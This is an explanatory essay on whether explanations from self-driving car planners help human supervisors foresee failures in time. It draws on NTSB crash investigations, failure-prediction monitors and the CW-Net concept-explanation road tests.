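# Do explanations help people foresee an AI system's mistakes in time to act, and how can this be measured?

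## What it means to foresee an automated system's mistake

People now supervise many machines that steer themselves, including cars that hold their lane and speed on the motorway, drones that fly set routes, and robotaxis. Somebody, on board or far away, may have to step in when the automation goes wrong. Increasingly, the part that decides is a learned controller, a system that uses a model trained on data to choose actions such as steering and braking. (In a car, the part that chooses the path is the planner.) Engineers can read a hand-written rule and work out when it will fail, but they can rarely do that with a trained model. Researchers and manufacturers have therefore tried to supply explanations, which tell a person what the system perceives, intends or bases its action on. They hope this information will let people foresee the system's mistakes soon enough to act. That hope combines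 several different achievements, which a single case can distinguish.

A car on automated driving comes up behind a cyclist. Its sensors detect him, but the planner gives him no weight and selects a path that runs through him. The car stops only because a separate emergency-braking function activates when the gap gets short. The driver has a screen that shows, moment by moment, which things the planner's choice depends on, and the cyclist is not among them. This example is slightly idealised, but *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes much the same behaviour in a test car at Motional, the robotaxi developer where Tomov works.

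There are five things the driver might achieve here:

1. She sees the explanation.
2. She holds a correct belief about why the car acts as it does.
3. She predicts what the car will do next.
4. She predicts that the car will fail.
5. She intervenes, and the intervention makes things safer.

She can complete any of these steps without reaching the next. She may read the screen, notice that it lists no cyclist, and blame a slow display. She believes the car stops for cyclists because she has watched it stop five times and can think of no other reason. To reach a correct belief, she must treat the cyclist's absence from the list as evidence about the planner, and such an absence is easy to overlook.

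Suppose she correctly concludes that the planner does not account for the cyclist and that something else has been doing the braking. Her mental model, or understanding of how the system behaves and why, is now correct but may be too incomplete to yield a prediction. To predict what the car will do on the next approach, she would need to know at what gap the emergency brake fires, and whether it fires at all for a cyclist who crosses at an angle. A driver who wrongly believes that the planner accounts for the cyclist predicts that the car will stop, and is right each time. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of a correct belief unless the right and wrong beliefs would lead to different predictions in that situation.

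Predicting the next action is also different from predicting a failure. A failure is an action or omission by the system that breaks a safety or performance criterion fixed before the test, so what counts as a failure depends on the criterion. If the car must not touch the cyclist, the emergency stop is a success, and the failure is the one approach on which the brake does not fire. If the planner must choose a path clear of the cyclist, every approach is a failure, even when the car stops in time. A driver who says "it will brake late, about here" may be right to the metre without realising that, under the second criterion, she is watching a failure. Under the first criterion, her prediction holds only until the approach on which the brake does not fire. Anticipation means correctly judging that a failure is coming before it happens, and for that she needs to know when the car will depart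 from its usual pattern.

Even then, she may be sure half a second too late, or she may be sure in time but brake hard with a lorry close behind. Once aware of the planner's mistake, the driver in the Motional test could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner in similar situations, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. This is a possible intervention rather than a measured one.

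People can also reach a later step on the list without going through the earlier ones. A driver who watches the road will brake for a cyclist without any idea of how the car's planner works. A safe outcome therefore does not show that the explanation had any effect. Evidence that an explanation corrected someone's belief is also not enough to show that anyone is safer.

### Knowing the system and knowing the moment

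A mental model lasts from one trip to the next, but a driver also needs to understand what is happening in the present few seconds. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator experiment, gives the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things nearby, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the cyclist case, the driver perceives the cyclist and the gap in the list, comprehends that the planner's path and the cyclist's path meet, and projects a late emergency stop or a collision.

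Predicting a car's next move requires both attention to the road and some understanding of how the car works, and a driver can have one without the other. A driver who wrongly thinks the planner has accounted for a cyclist may be watching the road with her foot over the brake. Another driver may know every limit of the system but be looking at a map.

How much foresight matters depends on whether the system announces its failures. A takeover request is an alert asking the person to take control, and a takeover occurs when the person takes control, whether or not the system requested it. In a silent failure, the system makes no request because it does not detect or announce that anything is wrong. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, trace such failures to a malfunction, a limit that the system cannot detect, or an object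 that it misclassifies or misses. Their example is a car that fails to sense one edge of its lane and begins to follow another road marking. By the system's own measurements, the car is still keeping to its lane. A better alarm can't simply be added, because the defect that sends the car off course also leaves the system with no reason to issue a warning.

Wang and colleagues separate two forms of silent failure. Either the system fails to detect the hazard, or it detects the hazard but plans a path that conflicts with it. The cyclist case described above is the second kind. They also note that some earlier work on explanations for drivers assumed that the system's internal picture matched the actual road, an assumption that is very often wrong in a silent failure. An explanation drawn from that picture can still help, but the person has to compare it with the road and notice the mismatch.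 She needs to foresee a silent failure or spot it unaided, whereas an announced one only requires her to respond well. Wang and colleagues think silent failures are likely the more common kind in the partially automated cars now on sale.

### Who has to act

Most regulators and manufacturers use the scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road Motor Vehicles* (2021) defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

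At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the person is still the driver. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals" and must supervise constantly. This duty remains even where the manufacturer allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user" in a role table that a law firm reproduces in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within its limited service area, and NHTSA describes the person as riding.

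A Level 2 driver's job includes catching silent failures. A Level 3 user waits for a request to take over, so they may not be watching when a failure produces no request. A Level 4 rider has no duty to watch, and the vehicle may not have pedals.

A passenger who sees the same cyclist and reads the same screen as the driver may hold correct beliefs, make correct predictions and foresee the failure, yet be able to do no more than shout or press a stop button. An explanation may still help her in other ways, such as by making her more comfortable or helping her make a well-founded decision about whether to ride again. A remote operator may have some or all of the controls, but he sees the road through cameras and a data link, possibly with a delay, and may join only after the car has stopped. He often has to start by building situation awareness from nothing. A safety driver in a robotaxi under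 test supervises it as a Level 2 driver would, even if the car is designed to reach Level 4. Results obtained with safety drivers do not automatically apply to people driving their own cars.

### A crash that a supervisor did not foresee

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. It hit the back of a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. The recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the Ford's driver or the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in its final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

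The driver had a chance to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A woman driving ahead of him had come upon the same car and changed lanes.

But the automation was unlikely to stop the car. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. This was meant to prevent false alarms, because at long range sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach enough confidence to act on a stationary target in conditions like these, at high speed and at night. The cruise control was working normally by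 Ford's specification, but it silently failed to meet the criterion that a car should not drive into a stationary one.

The driver may have failed to foresee the mistake because he had the wrong mental model of the system. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not say that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for stationary vehicles. The NTSB instead concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, and relied on it too much anyway. He had bought the car new and put more than 11,000 miles on it, and he had shown knowledge of the system when he talked to Ford's staff after the crash. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin on what matters most here, which is whether he knew about this particular limit. A driver can know that a system has limits without knowing this one, and the investigators never interviewed him because he declined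 through his attorney.

The evidence about his situation awareness is much firmer. The car's driver-monitoring camera had triggered two alerts for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after at least five seconds of continuous inattention. Neither alert warned him about the Honda. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for a total of 0.4 seconds at most by the recorded data (the NTSB's analysis elsewhere puts it at about one second). Between glances he looked for longer at the console screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. Whatever he believed about the cruise control, he was missing the first of the three levels, perception, on which the other two depend. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the monitoring system's timer, and the system classified him as attentive during those five seconds.

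Expectation probably also played a part, since traffic was sparse and few drivers expect a parked car in the middle lane of an interstate. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained hazards. Participants saw each scene briefly and missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. People who supervise a system that nearly always works are in a similar position.

The second crash in the same report, in Philadelphia a week later, gives some idea of what an explanation could have shown him. There too, a Mach-E on BlueCruise struck a stationary car, and its log first shows that car as a stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact. (The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing of the crash.) Until then, a display of stationary vehicles detected ahead would have been empty. An empty display would have been useful only to a driver who was also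 watching the road and could see the car.

When the NTSB announced its findings in 2026, it called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards for partial automation, and for driver monitoring that detects distraction better. In its final report, dated 31 March 2026, the board asks NHTSA to require monitoring that keeps disengagement, complacency and misuse to a minimum, and asks Ford to make its own system add up short distractions over a longer period. The board cannot enforce these recommendations. It also describes a lack of federal guidance for partial automation in passenger cars, and notes that the European New Car Assessment Programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already test driver monitoring more stringently. None of the six new recommendations is for a display of what the car has and has not detected. The board wants the supervisor to watch the road,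 and the San Antonio evidence supports that aim.

Still, Ford's engineers had chosen the 65 mph limit, and Ford could have printed it in the manual. The planner that gives a cyclist no weight isn't following a written rule, so even its developers may not learn of this limit until somebody finds a way to show what its choices depend on.

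## What an explanation can show before a failure

A car's display may reveal an undocumented limit of the system while the car is moving. It can show four signs of a coming failure: an object missing from those the system has detected, a planned path that crosses a hazard, a wrong reason for a correct action, and low confidence. The driver has to compare each sign with something else before it means much, and the signs give very different amounts of notice.

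### What the driver has to compare

For a simulator experiment, Wang and colleagues built a head-up display that drew coloured boxes round what the system detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, yellow for lights and signs. In some silent failures, the hazard had no box. To notice this, a driver has to compare the boxes with the road, and she can recognise the failure only once she can see the hazard and the system would normally have marked it. If the system usually marks pedestrians at 60 metres, a missing box at 100 metres is not evidence of a failure. At 50 km/h, a driver who is 60 metres from a pedestrian has a little over four seconds to notice the missing box and act.

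Some hazards are hidden at first, so the driver cannot compare them with the display. In one of the scenarios, a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked car, which the driver can see from about 70 metres. Until the pedestrian steps out, a display with no box for him is correct, and the parked car is the driver's only clue to the hazard.

Another version of the display drew the planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, with shading to show the car's margin to brake or steer. Here too the driver checks the display against the road, but she also has to judge where everyone will be when the car arrives. The line can give her at most three to five seconds' notice. Its far end is the least reliable part because the planner keeps revising the path. A line that crosses a cyclist four seconds ahead may bend around him a moment later. A mistake is easiest to foresee when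 the line runs straight through a pedestrian whom the display hasn't marked with a box.

Drivers can notice low confidence, shown as a number or a colour, without checking it against the road. But they have to know what value is normal and how often the system fails at lower ones. This warning can come early, for instance when rain starts to degrade the cameras, but there is none when the system is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their display to avoid overloading drivers.

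An explanation can give the most warning when it shows that the system did the right thing for the wrong reason. In the cyclist case, the cyclist was missing from the list even when the car stopped safely, so a driver could learn of the fault days before it mattered. To notice it, she would have to compare the displayed reason with her own idea of why the car should brake. The explanation would also have to be faithful, meaning that it shows what actually determined the action, because a plausible but invented reason would hide the fault.

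Some newer driving models generate a written chain of reasoning along with a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a runtime monitor that checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre stated in the model's text. The monitor would catch a path that goes ahead when the text states that the car will yield, but it would pass a path that consistently follows a bad reason.

Wang and colleagues distinguish retrospective explanations, which justify an action after a failure, from the forward-looking information that their display shows continuously. A driver with seconds to act needs the forward-looking information. But the distinction is less clear in the cyclist case, because an explanation of why the car braked last time is also evidence about what it will do next time.

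### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the system's record of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
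| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

Uber's software discarded an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as stationary, or as traffic moving along the road.

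A display of these outputs could have given an attentive operator more than three seconds' notice. The system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the operator could have seen that her label kept changing and that her predicted movement did not match what she was doing. The car's planned path would have looked harmless for longer, because 1.5 seconds before impact it still went round her to the right.

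The system reported no fault. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the situation met its definition of an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

An on-screen explanation would probably not have saved the woman that night, because the operator was looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone.

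### When the explanation fails with the system

The Tempe software detected an object but mislabeled it. If a system doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, it has nothing to display about him, and the driver has to notice for herself that he is missing from the display.

People are not especially good at noticing that something is missing. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that to conclude something is absent, a person must believe she would have noticed it if it were there. In the detection experiments he reviews, people judge absence more slowly than presence and with less confidence, even when they are right. The *Stage 2 Registered Report* on metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception notes that, similarly, people in visual search typically take longer to find a target marked by a missing feature than one marked by an added feature.

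Similarly, a driver needs to believe that her display would be showing a box by now if the system had detected the man. For that she has to know the display's range, delay and reliability. Mazor adds that an omission stands out when the expectation is precise, as when the letter J is missing between I and K. A missing box should therefore stand out on a display that reliably boxes every pedestrian, but drivers would learn to ignore gaps if the boxes flickered. This is an inference from laboratory tasks, some of which used faint patterns, and the view through a windscreen in traffic is much busier.

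The gap may also come from the explanation itself. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) reports that CW-Net, a method that expresses a car's planning in named concepts, could not detect its own "bike" concept. The paper suggests that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that the training method was ineffective. If such a display doesn't show "bike" when a cyclist is present, the driver cannot tell whether the planner failed to account for the cyclist or the explanation method failed to detect him. If the planner and the explanation method are both trained on data with few cyclists, the two failures will tend to happen together.

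### Explanation or warning?

One argument against relying on displays is that if software can detect that the car is about to fail, it should sound an alarm or brake. An alarm reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, and she doesn't have to interpret a picture first. Suppose the planned path crosses a pedestrian whom the system has detected and marked with a box. The software has both positions and can compute the crossing, so leaving the driver to spot it wastes time she may not have. The software can also sound an alarm when its confidence score falls low enough to worry a driver.

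According to this argument, explanations are most useful for failures that the system cannot detect, because the driver can supply what the software lacks. For example, the driver may see a pedestrian that the system has not marked, or know that the car should take account of a cyclist before emergency braking is needed.

One reply is that a warning does not tell people what to do. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) discusses an earlier experiment in which beeps several seconds before a handover led drivers to leave their other task sooner and look more at the road. The drivers still had to work out why the car was handing over control. Tabrez and colleagues proposed to test spoken alerts that named the object, its direction or both. They expected a short phrase giving both to work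 better than a full sentence, which takes longer to hear. They reported no results, and even "pedestrian, left" leaves the driver to choose between braking and steering. The proposed alerts do show that one message can both warn and explain.

Engineers also choose how much evidence triggers an alarm, so detection is not all or nothing, as the argument assumes. Uber's software had evidence of an emergency one second before it sounded the alert. The delay, like Ford's 65 mph limit, was meant to avoid false alarms. A display could show some of the evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm, and a driver with a clear view may be able to tell at a glance whether the danger is real, even when the sensors cannot. But she will also see many false signs of danger, and she may stop looking at the display. So the argument holds for failures that a system can detect reliably, but it leaves open how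 much of the weaker evidence is worth showing.

### Predicting failures automatically

Better failure detection would leave less for the driver to do, and researchers have pursued it for years. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes how Kuhn and colleagues predicted disengagements, the points at which automated driving ends, from the vehicle's state and the number of objects detected. Kuhn's group treated the driving system as a black box, and in separate work used sequences of planned paths.

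Tabrez and colleagues also wanted to predict the kind of failure, so that the alert could name it. Their proposed method uses a model of the car and its surroundings to simulate many possible continuations with randomly chosen control inputs. An algorithm groups the outcomes by expected reward, a number that is low when things go badly. Groups that are both likely and bad count as failure modes. The method then looks for the shortest combination of ready-made descriptions that covers the situations in each failure mode, and the alert speaks that combination as the label. They meant the procedure to run before a handover, but in 2020 it was only a framework, with two driver studies planned. It would also miss some of the hazards the car misses, because the simulations would leave out any pedestrian missing from the model.

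Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, have a working monitor, though it gives a score rather than a spoken reason. They attached it to three driving policies, another name for learned controllers, and left them unchanged. Each policy holds internal vectors for nearby road users, for the car's own plan and for features of the map. The monitor turns each vector into a risk value ℓ by a learned weighted sum, and combines the N values into a single score g:

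g = τ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ/τ)]

When τ is small, g is close to the highest single value, so one dangerous cyclist among twenty harmless cars still produces a high g. Dividing by N keeps a scene from scoring higher just because it is crowded. In training, a moment counts as positive if it falls in the two seconds up to a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. The monitor issues an alert when g, rescaled to between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold.

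Liang and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, with a threshold that allowed false alerts in at most 5% of the frames with no failure close ahead, or up to three seconds per minute of uneventful driving. The monitor caught about 50% of failures by one policy and just over 70% by each of the other two. It gave an average of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds' notice, counting missed failures as zero, which works out to roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. It can run in real time, adding less than 3% to the policy's computing time. No people took part, and Liang and colleagues say that responses to the alerts still need assessment.

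A monitor may not need to look inside a policy to predict its failures. Advani and colleagues trained one classifier on the internal planning features of VAD, a planner that Liang's group also used, and another on only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. They counted a plan as a failure if its average position error was more than two metres. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier trained on internal features scored 0.868 and the one without them scored 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second classifier made no statistically clear difference.

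This definition of failure depends on the planned path, so it might have favoured a classifier that was given the path. Advani and colleagues therefore tried other definitions, based on closeness to other road users and contact with the road boundary, and again found no clear benefit from adding the internal features. Liang's monitor did beat most of the output-based monitors on most measures, but those were adapted risk scores, whereas Advani's group trained its own classifier on labelled failures. The results may differ because the two groups chose baselines of different strength.

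This is mildly encouraging for displays, because much of the information that predicts a failure seems to lie in things a car can already show, such as its speed and planned path. However, a trained classifier extracted this information from recorded driving, and a person looking at the same path might not be able to. Advani and colleagues designed their monitors for use while driving but did not test them on drivers.

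### Errors inside the policy and in its training record

A general risk score does not show what is wrong. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for one specific fault, a wrong internal prediction of where another vehicle will go. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read out from a policy's internal values which 12.5-metre grid square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

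In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the other vehicle was weak and diffuse at first. It became concentrated near the car only in the last second, which Jeon and colleagues judge too late for effective avoidance. The policy in these drives was trained to imitate human drivers. A policy trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though it had far fewer collisions to analyse. A driver watching a display of these predictions would have seen little until that last second. Before then, the sign of trouble would have been the lack of a strong prediction for a vehicle she could see approaching.

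The researchers then altered the predictions by shifting the internal vector for the other vehicle towards a different future position, and read out the car's plan from a later layer of the network. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy, and 40 of 64 for a third model. In only 34 of these 181 cases were the researchers correcting a real misprediction. In the rest, they introduced a false conflict to see whether the plan would avoid it. The results support a causal link from predictions to plans, so it makes sense to monitor prediction errors. But the researchers already knew where the other vehicle would go, and that information isn't available on the road.

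Jeon and colleagues also found that removing all the other vehicles from a scene made the policies leave the road more often, although driving should have become easier. The policies had been staying on the road partly for a wrong reason, because something about the presence of traffic helped them. A driver would have no reason to suspect this in ordinary traffic. All this was offline analysis in simulation, without drivers.

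*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) looks for reasons in the training record instead. Its simulated car has a table with a value for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest value. Each training step adjusts one entry in the table. The researchers log every step, so they can replay the training exactly with chosen events left out. When they left out the "bad experiences" of the last 1,200 training episodes (such as collisions, leaving the road and passing too close), the car reached its goal from none of 40 starting points, compared with 33 for the original. The result was also zero when they kept the events but removed their penalties.

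To explain a decision, the method compares the original agent with an altered one that fails from the same start. It finds the last decision in the two seconds before the failure at which the original would have acted differently. It then searches for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounts for the difference. For 46 of 47 such decisions, removing that group or its penalties made the original agent choose the failing action, and the median group contained one event. In one case, the original agent braked and steered left where the altered agent drove straight on. The original did this because driving straight on in that situation had taken the car off the road in training episode 435.

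These are failures of the altered agents. The explanation shows why the original agent would have avoided them, but it does not predict the original agent's failures. It also often came too late for the original agent to prevent the failure. When the researchers handed control to the original agent at the explained decision, that agent reached the goal in three of nine cases. In the other six, the car was already within 0.8 seconds of leaving the road.

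D'BEAST analyses a log after the event, and Irfan and colleagues did not test it on people. Exact replay also depends on the table. With a neural-network planner, the results would have to be estimated, which would introduce errors. Some of the explaining groups may be small only because two actions had nearly equal values. A developer could still use the method between drives to find safe choices that depend on a single bad experience, which are worth testing again before the car returns to that junction.

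## The CW-Net road tests: correcting wrong beliefs about a self-driving car

CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, works on a neural-network planner while the car is moving, whereas D'BEAST traces a choice to its causes after the drive and only for a car that keeps its values in a table. Eoin Kenny, then at MIT, built CW-Net with colleagues there and at Motional, and they tested it on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* appeared as a preprint in November 2024, and Nature published a later version under the same title on 2 September 2026. The two versions report different experiments. The formulas, the concept scores, the details of the track tests and a study of 120 people come from the preprint, while the studies of how well people predict the car's behaviour come from the Nature version.

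### From trajectories to named concepts

The original planner receives a description of the scene, s, containing the car, the other road users, the map and the route. An encoder H compresses s into a vector h, and a generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate to give a vector zᵢ. A reward layer R then turns each zᵢ into one number, which estimates how closely that trajectory resembles what a human driver would do:

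zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ)

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The planner selects the candidate with the highest reward. Kenny's group trained it on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the drivers' behavior.

Everything the planner uses to compare trajectories is in the vectors zᵢ, but their entries have no names. CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. A classifier C turns zᵢ into a list of scores cᵢ, one for each concept. The concepts are types of driving scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV), "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE) and "close to cyclist" (BIKE). A new reward layer R′ computes the reward from those scores alone:

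cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The planner again selects the highest reward, and the dashboard shows the concept scores of the winning trajectory as percentages.

Kenny's group froze H, G and E, so training changed only the two new parts. It used two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The first compares the concept scores with labels that give the type of scene. The preprint refers to a focal loss here, which in its standard form is

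L(concept) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 has a hundredth of the weight it would have under a plain logarithmic loss, so rare and difficult scenes have more influence on the training.

The second loss is a cross-entropy over the candidates. If b is the trajectory that the original planner would have selected, the standard form is

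L(reward) = −log[exp(r′_b) / Σⱼ exp(r′ⱼ)]

This loss is small when R′ gives b a much higher reward than the other candidates. Its target is the original planner's choice rather than the human driver's, so CW-Net learns to copy that planner's mistakes along with its good decisions. The explanations depend on this copying, because if CW-Net drove better than the planner it replaced, its display would no longer explain that planner's faults.

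CW-Net seems to copy the original planner closely. In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, each decision affected what the car met next, and the two planners differed by less than 1% on every measure. These measures are averages over many scenes, though, so the planners could still choose differently at a particular junction.

### Do the named concepts determine the choice?

Kenny's group calls these explanations causally faithful because the ranking of trajectories depends only on the concept scores. Tomov points out that an explanation in ordinary language, generated after the decision, offers no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers the scores in cᵢ and not the names the driver reads, so a score can determine the car's choice and still have the wrong name.

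This can happen through concept leakage, in which a concept unit carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose the ASV unit also takes high values where the road narrows, because that helps R′ copy the original planner, which brakes there. The unit's value does make the car brake, but the driver reads "approaching stopped vehicle", looks for one, and forms a false belief about why the car braked.

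The preprint's classification scores make leakage a serious possibility. On held-out scenes, the classifier had a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31. Recall means that it found about three-quarters of the scenes that carried a given label. Precision means that when it assigned a concept, the label agreed less than a quarter of the time. F1 combines the two, and 1 would be perfect. (The two averages alone would give about 0.35, so the group presumably calculated F1 for each concept before averaging.)

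Yet the car drove as well as before. The simplest explanation is that the concept units also hold useful information that their names don't describe. If they held only what the names describe, R′ would have been choosing trajectories from a poor description of the scene, and the car would probably have driven worse.

These results give reason to suspect leakage but do not establish it, because they could have other explanations. Precision depends on the cut-off at which a score counts as a detection, whereas R′ uses the whole range of scores. Low precision is also common for rare concepts, and some of the apparent errors may be correct detections in scenes that nobody had labelled. The benchmark may also consist mostly of easy driving, for which a rough description is enough.

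The way CW-Net ranks trajectories is a stronger reason for suspicion. The labels describe types of scene, and every candidate trajectory belongs to the same scene. If the classifier were perfect, giving every candidate exactly the scores that match the scene's label, all the cᵢ would be identical, R′ would give every candidate the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The ranking must therefore depend on score differences that the scene's label does not determine.

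Those differences may still be meaningful. "Close to another vehicle" describes a path that passes half a metre from a parked van better than one that stops well short, and the classifier may have learned this distinction without being trained to make it. But the differences may equally reflect how hard each candidate brakes, even though the label has nothing to do with braking.

The form of the scores also allows for leakage. In many concept models, the layer that makes the decision receives probabilities. PyC Team's *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a guide to models of this general kind, describes the usual arrangement, in which each concept output lies between 0 and 1. According to the preprint's formulas, R′ instead receives logits, the unbounded scores from which the displayed percentages are computed. For a concept scored on its own, a probability of 0.9% corresponds to a logit of about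 −4.7, and 0.01% to about −9.2. R′ therefore receives very different numbers in the two cases, though the driver sees a reading below 1% in both.

Training may also encourage leakage. In the PyC guide's general formula, one term trains the final layer to predict the answer from the true concepts, and a separate term trains the classifier to predict the concepts from the input. Encoding extra information about the answer therefore doesn't reduce the classifier's loss. Kenny's group, by contrast, trained C and R′ jointly. If the reward loss also adjusted C, as joint training usually implies, it would have pushed each concept unit towards whatever helped R′ copy the original planner.

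*What's in the Bottle*, a survey of concept models, distinguishes what a concept means (its semantics) from how the model detects it in data (its grounding). CW-Net's concepts, such as "stopped vehicle", have meanings any driver would know, but their grounding is weak according to the preprint's figures. Clear names could make that weakness harder to notice.

A developer could test for leakage by replacing the classifier's scores with scores derived from correct labels and checking whether R′ ranked the trajectories the same way. For a single incident, the developer could lower the ASV score in a recorded scene and see whether the planner still chose to stop. This would show how the unit affects the planner's decision. The developer could also vary the scene to see what the unit responds to.

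A further problem would remain even without leakage. A ranking depends on how the candidates differ, but the dashboard shows the scores of the winner only. If R′ is a simple weighted sum with a weight wₘ for concept m, the difference in reward between candidates a and b is

r′ₐ − r′_b = Σₘ wₘ(cₐₘ − c_bₘ)

A concept that scores 72% for both candidates has no effect on the choice between them, even if it is the largest number on the screen. A concept that scores 12% for the winner and 2% for its rival may have decided the choice. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a particular concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. The architecture supports only the weaker claim that the concept scores together determined the ranking. A driver who takes the highest percentage as the reason is making a reasonable guess.

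The scores also explain only the choice among the candidates that G proposes. If G never proposes a path around a parked van, no concept score can explain why the car didn't take one. They also don't cover any system that overrides the planner afterwards, which mattered a great deal on the track.

### Three stops on the track

The tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with three people in the car. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests, engaged self-driving at the start of each test, and took over if the car drove unsafely. An engineer ran CW-Net, and a researcher directed the testing. The dashboard showed the concept percentages and a map with the detected objects and the planned trajectory in green.

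The preprint presents three situations as cases where the explanations were beneficial. They show that the display can correct a wrong belief. Because the group selected them because the explanations helped, they don't show how often the display would help, or how often it would lead a driver to suspect the wrong cause.

In the first situation, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high probability for CLOSE, which suggested that the car was stopping because of vehicles parked nearby. To check, the driver took manual control, moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and engaged self-driving again. The probability fell and the car set off. The group also fitted a relation between CLOSE and the car's speed across its tests, and this relation matched the stop and the start.

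The driver's change in behaviour here was the move that got the stuck car going. This is a useful result, but the display was a less reliable explanation of the car's behaviour than in the other two situations. The group was using a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the part that selected the trajectory, so CLOSE did not determine the trajectory. It showed what could be read from the planner's internal state, but the planner might not have been using that information, so the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply to this case.

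The evidence that the parked vehicles mattered therefore comes from moving the car. That is better evidence than a correlation, but the move also changed the car's position relative to everything else nearby, perhaps including the zone, and gave the planner a fresh start. In simulation, the original planner had been slightly weak at starting from a stop, so the car may have stopped for one reason and stayed stopped for another. Moving the other vehicles and leaving the test car in place would have been a cleaner check.

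The researchers could check the driver's belief more cleanly at another spot, where the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The ASV probability peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the run, the car still stopped in the same place.

The two runs were very similar. The group compared their profiles of ASV probability and of speed, after stretching the time axes to align them. The distances between the profiles were 1.12 and 1.6, where 0 means identical, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average. Across the tests, the car also tended to brake after the ASV probability rose above 50%.

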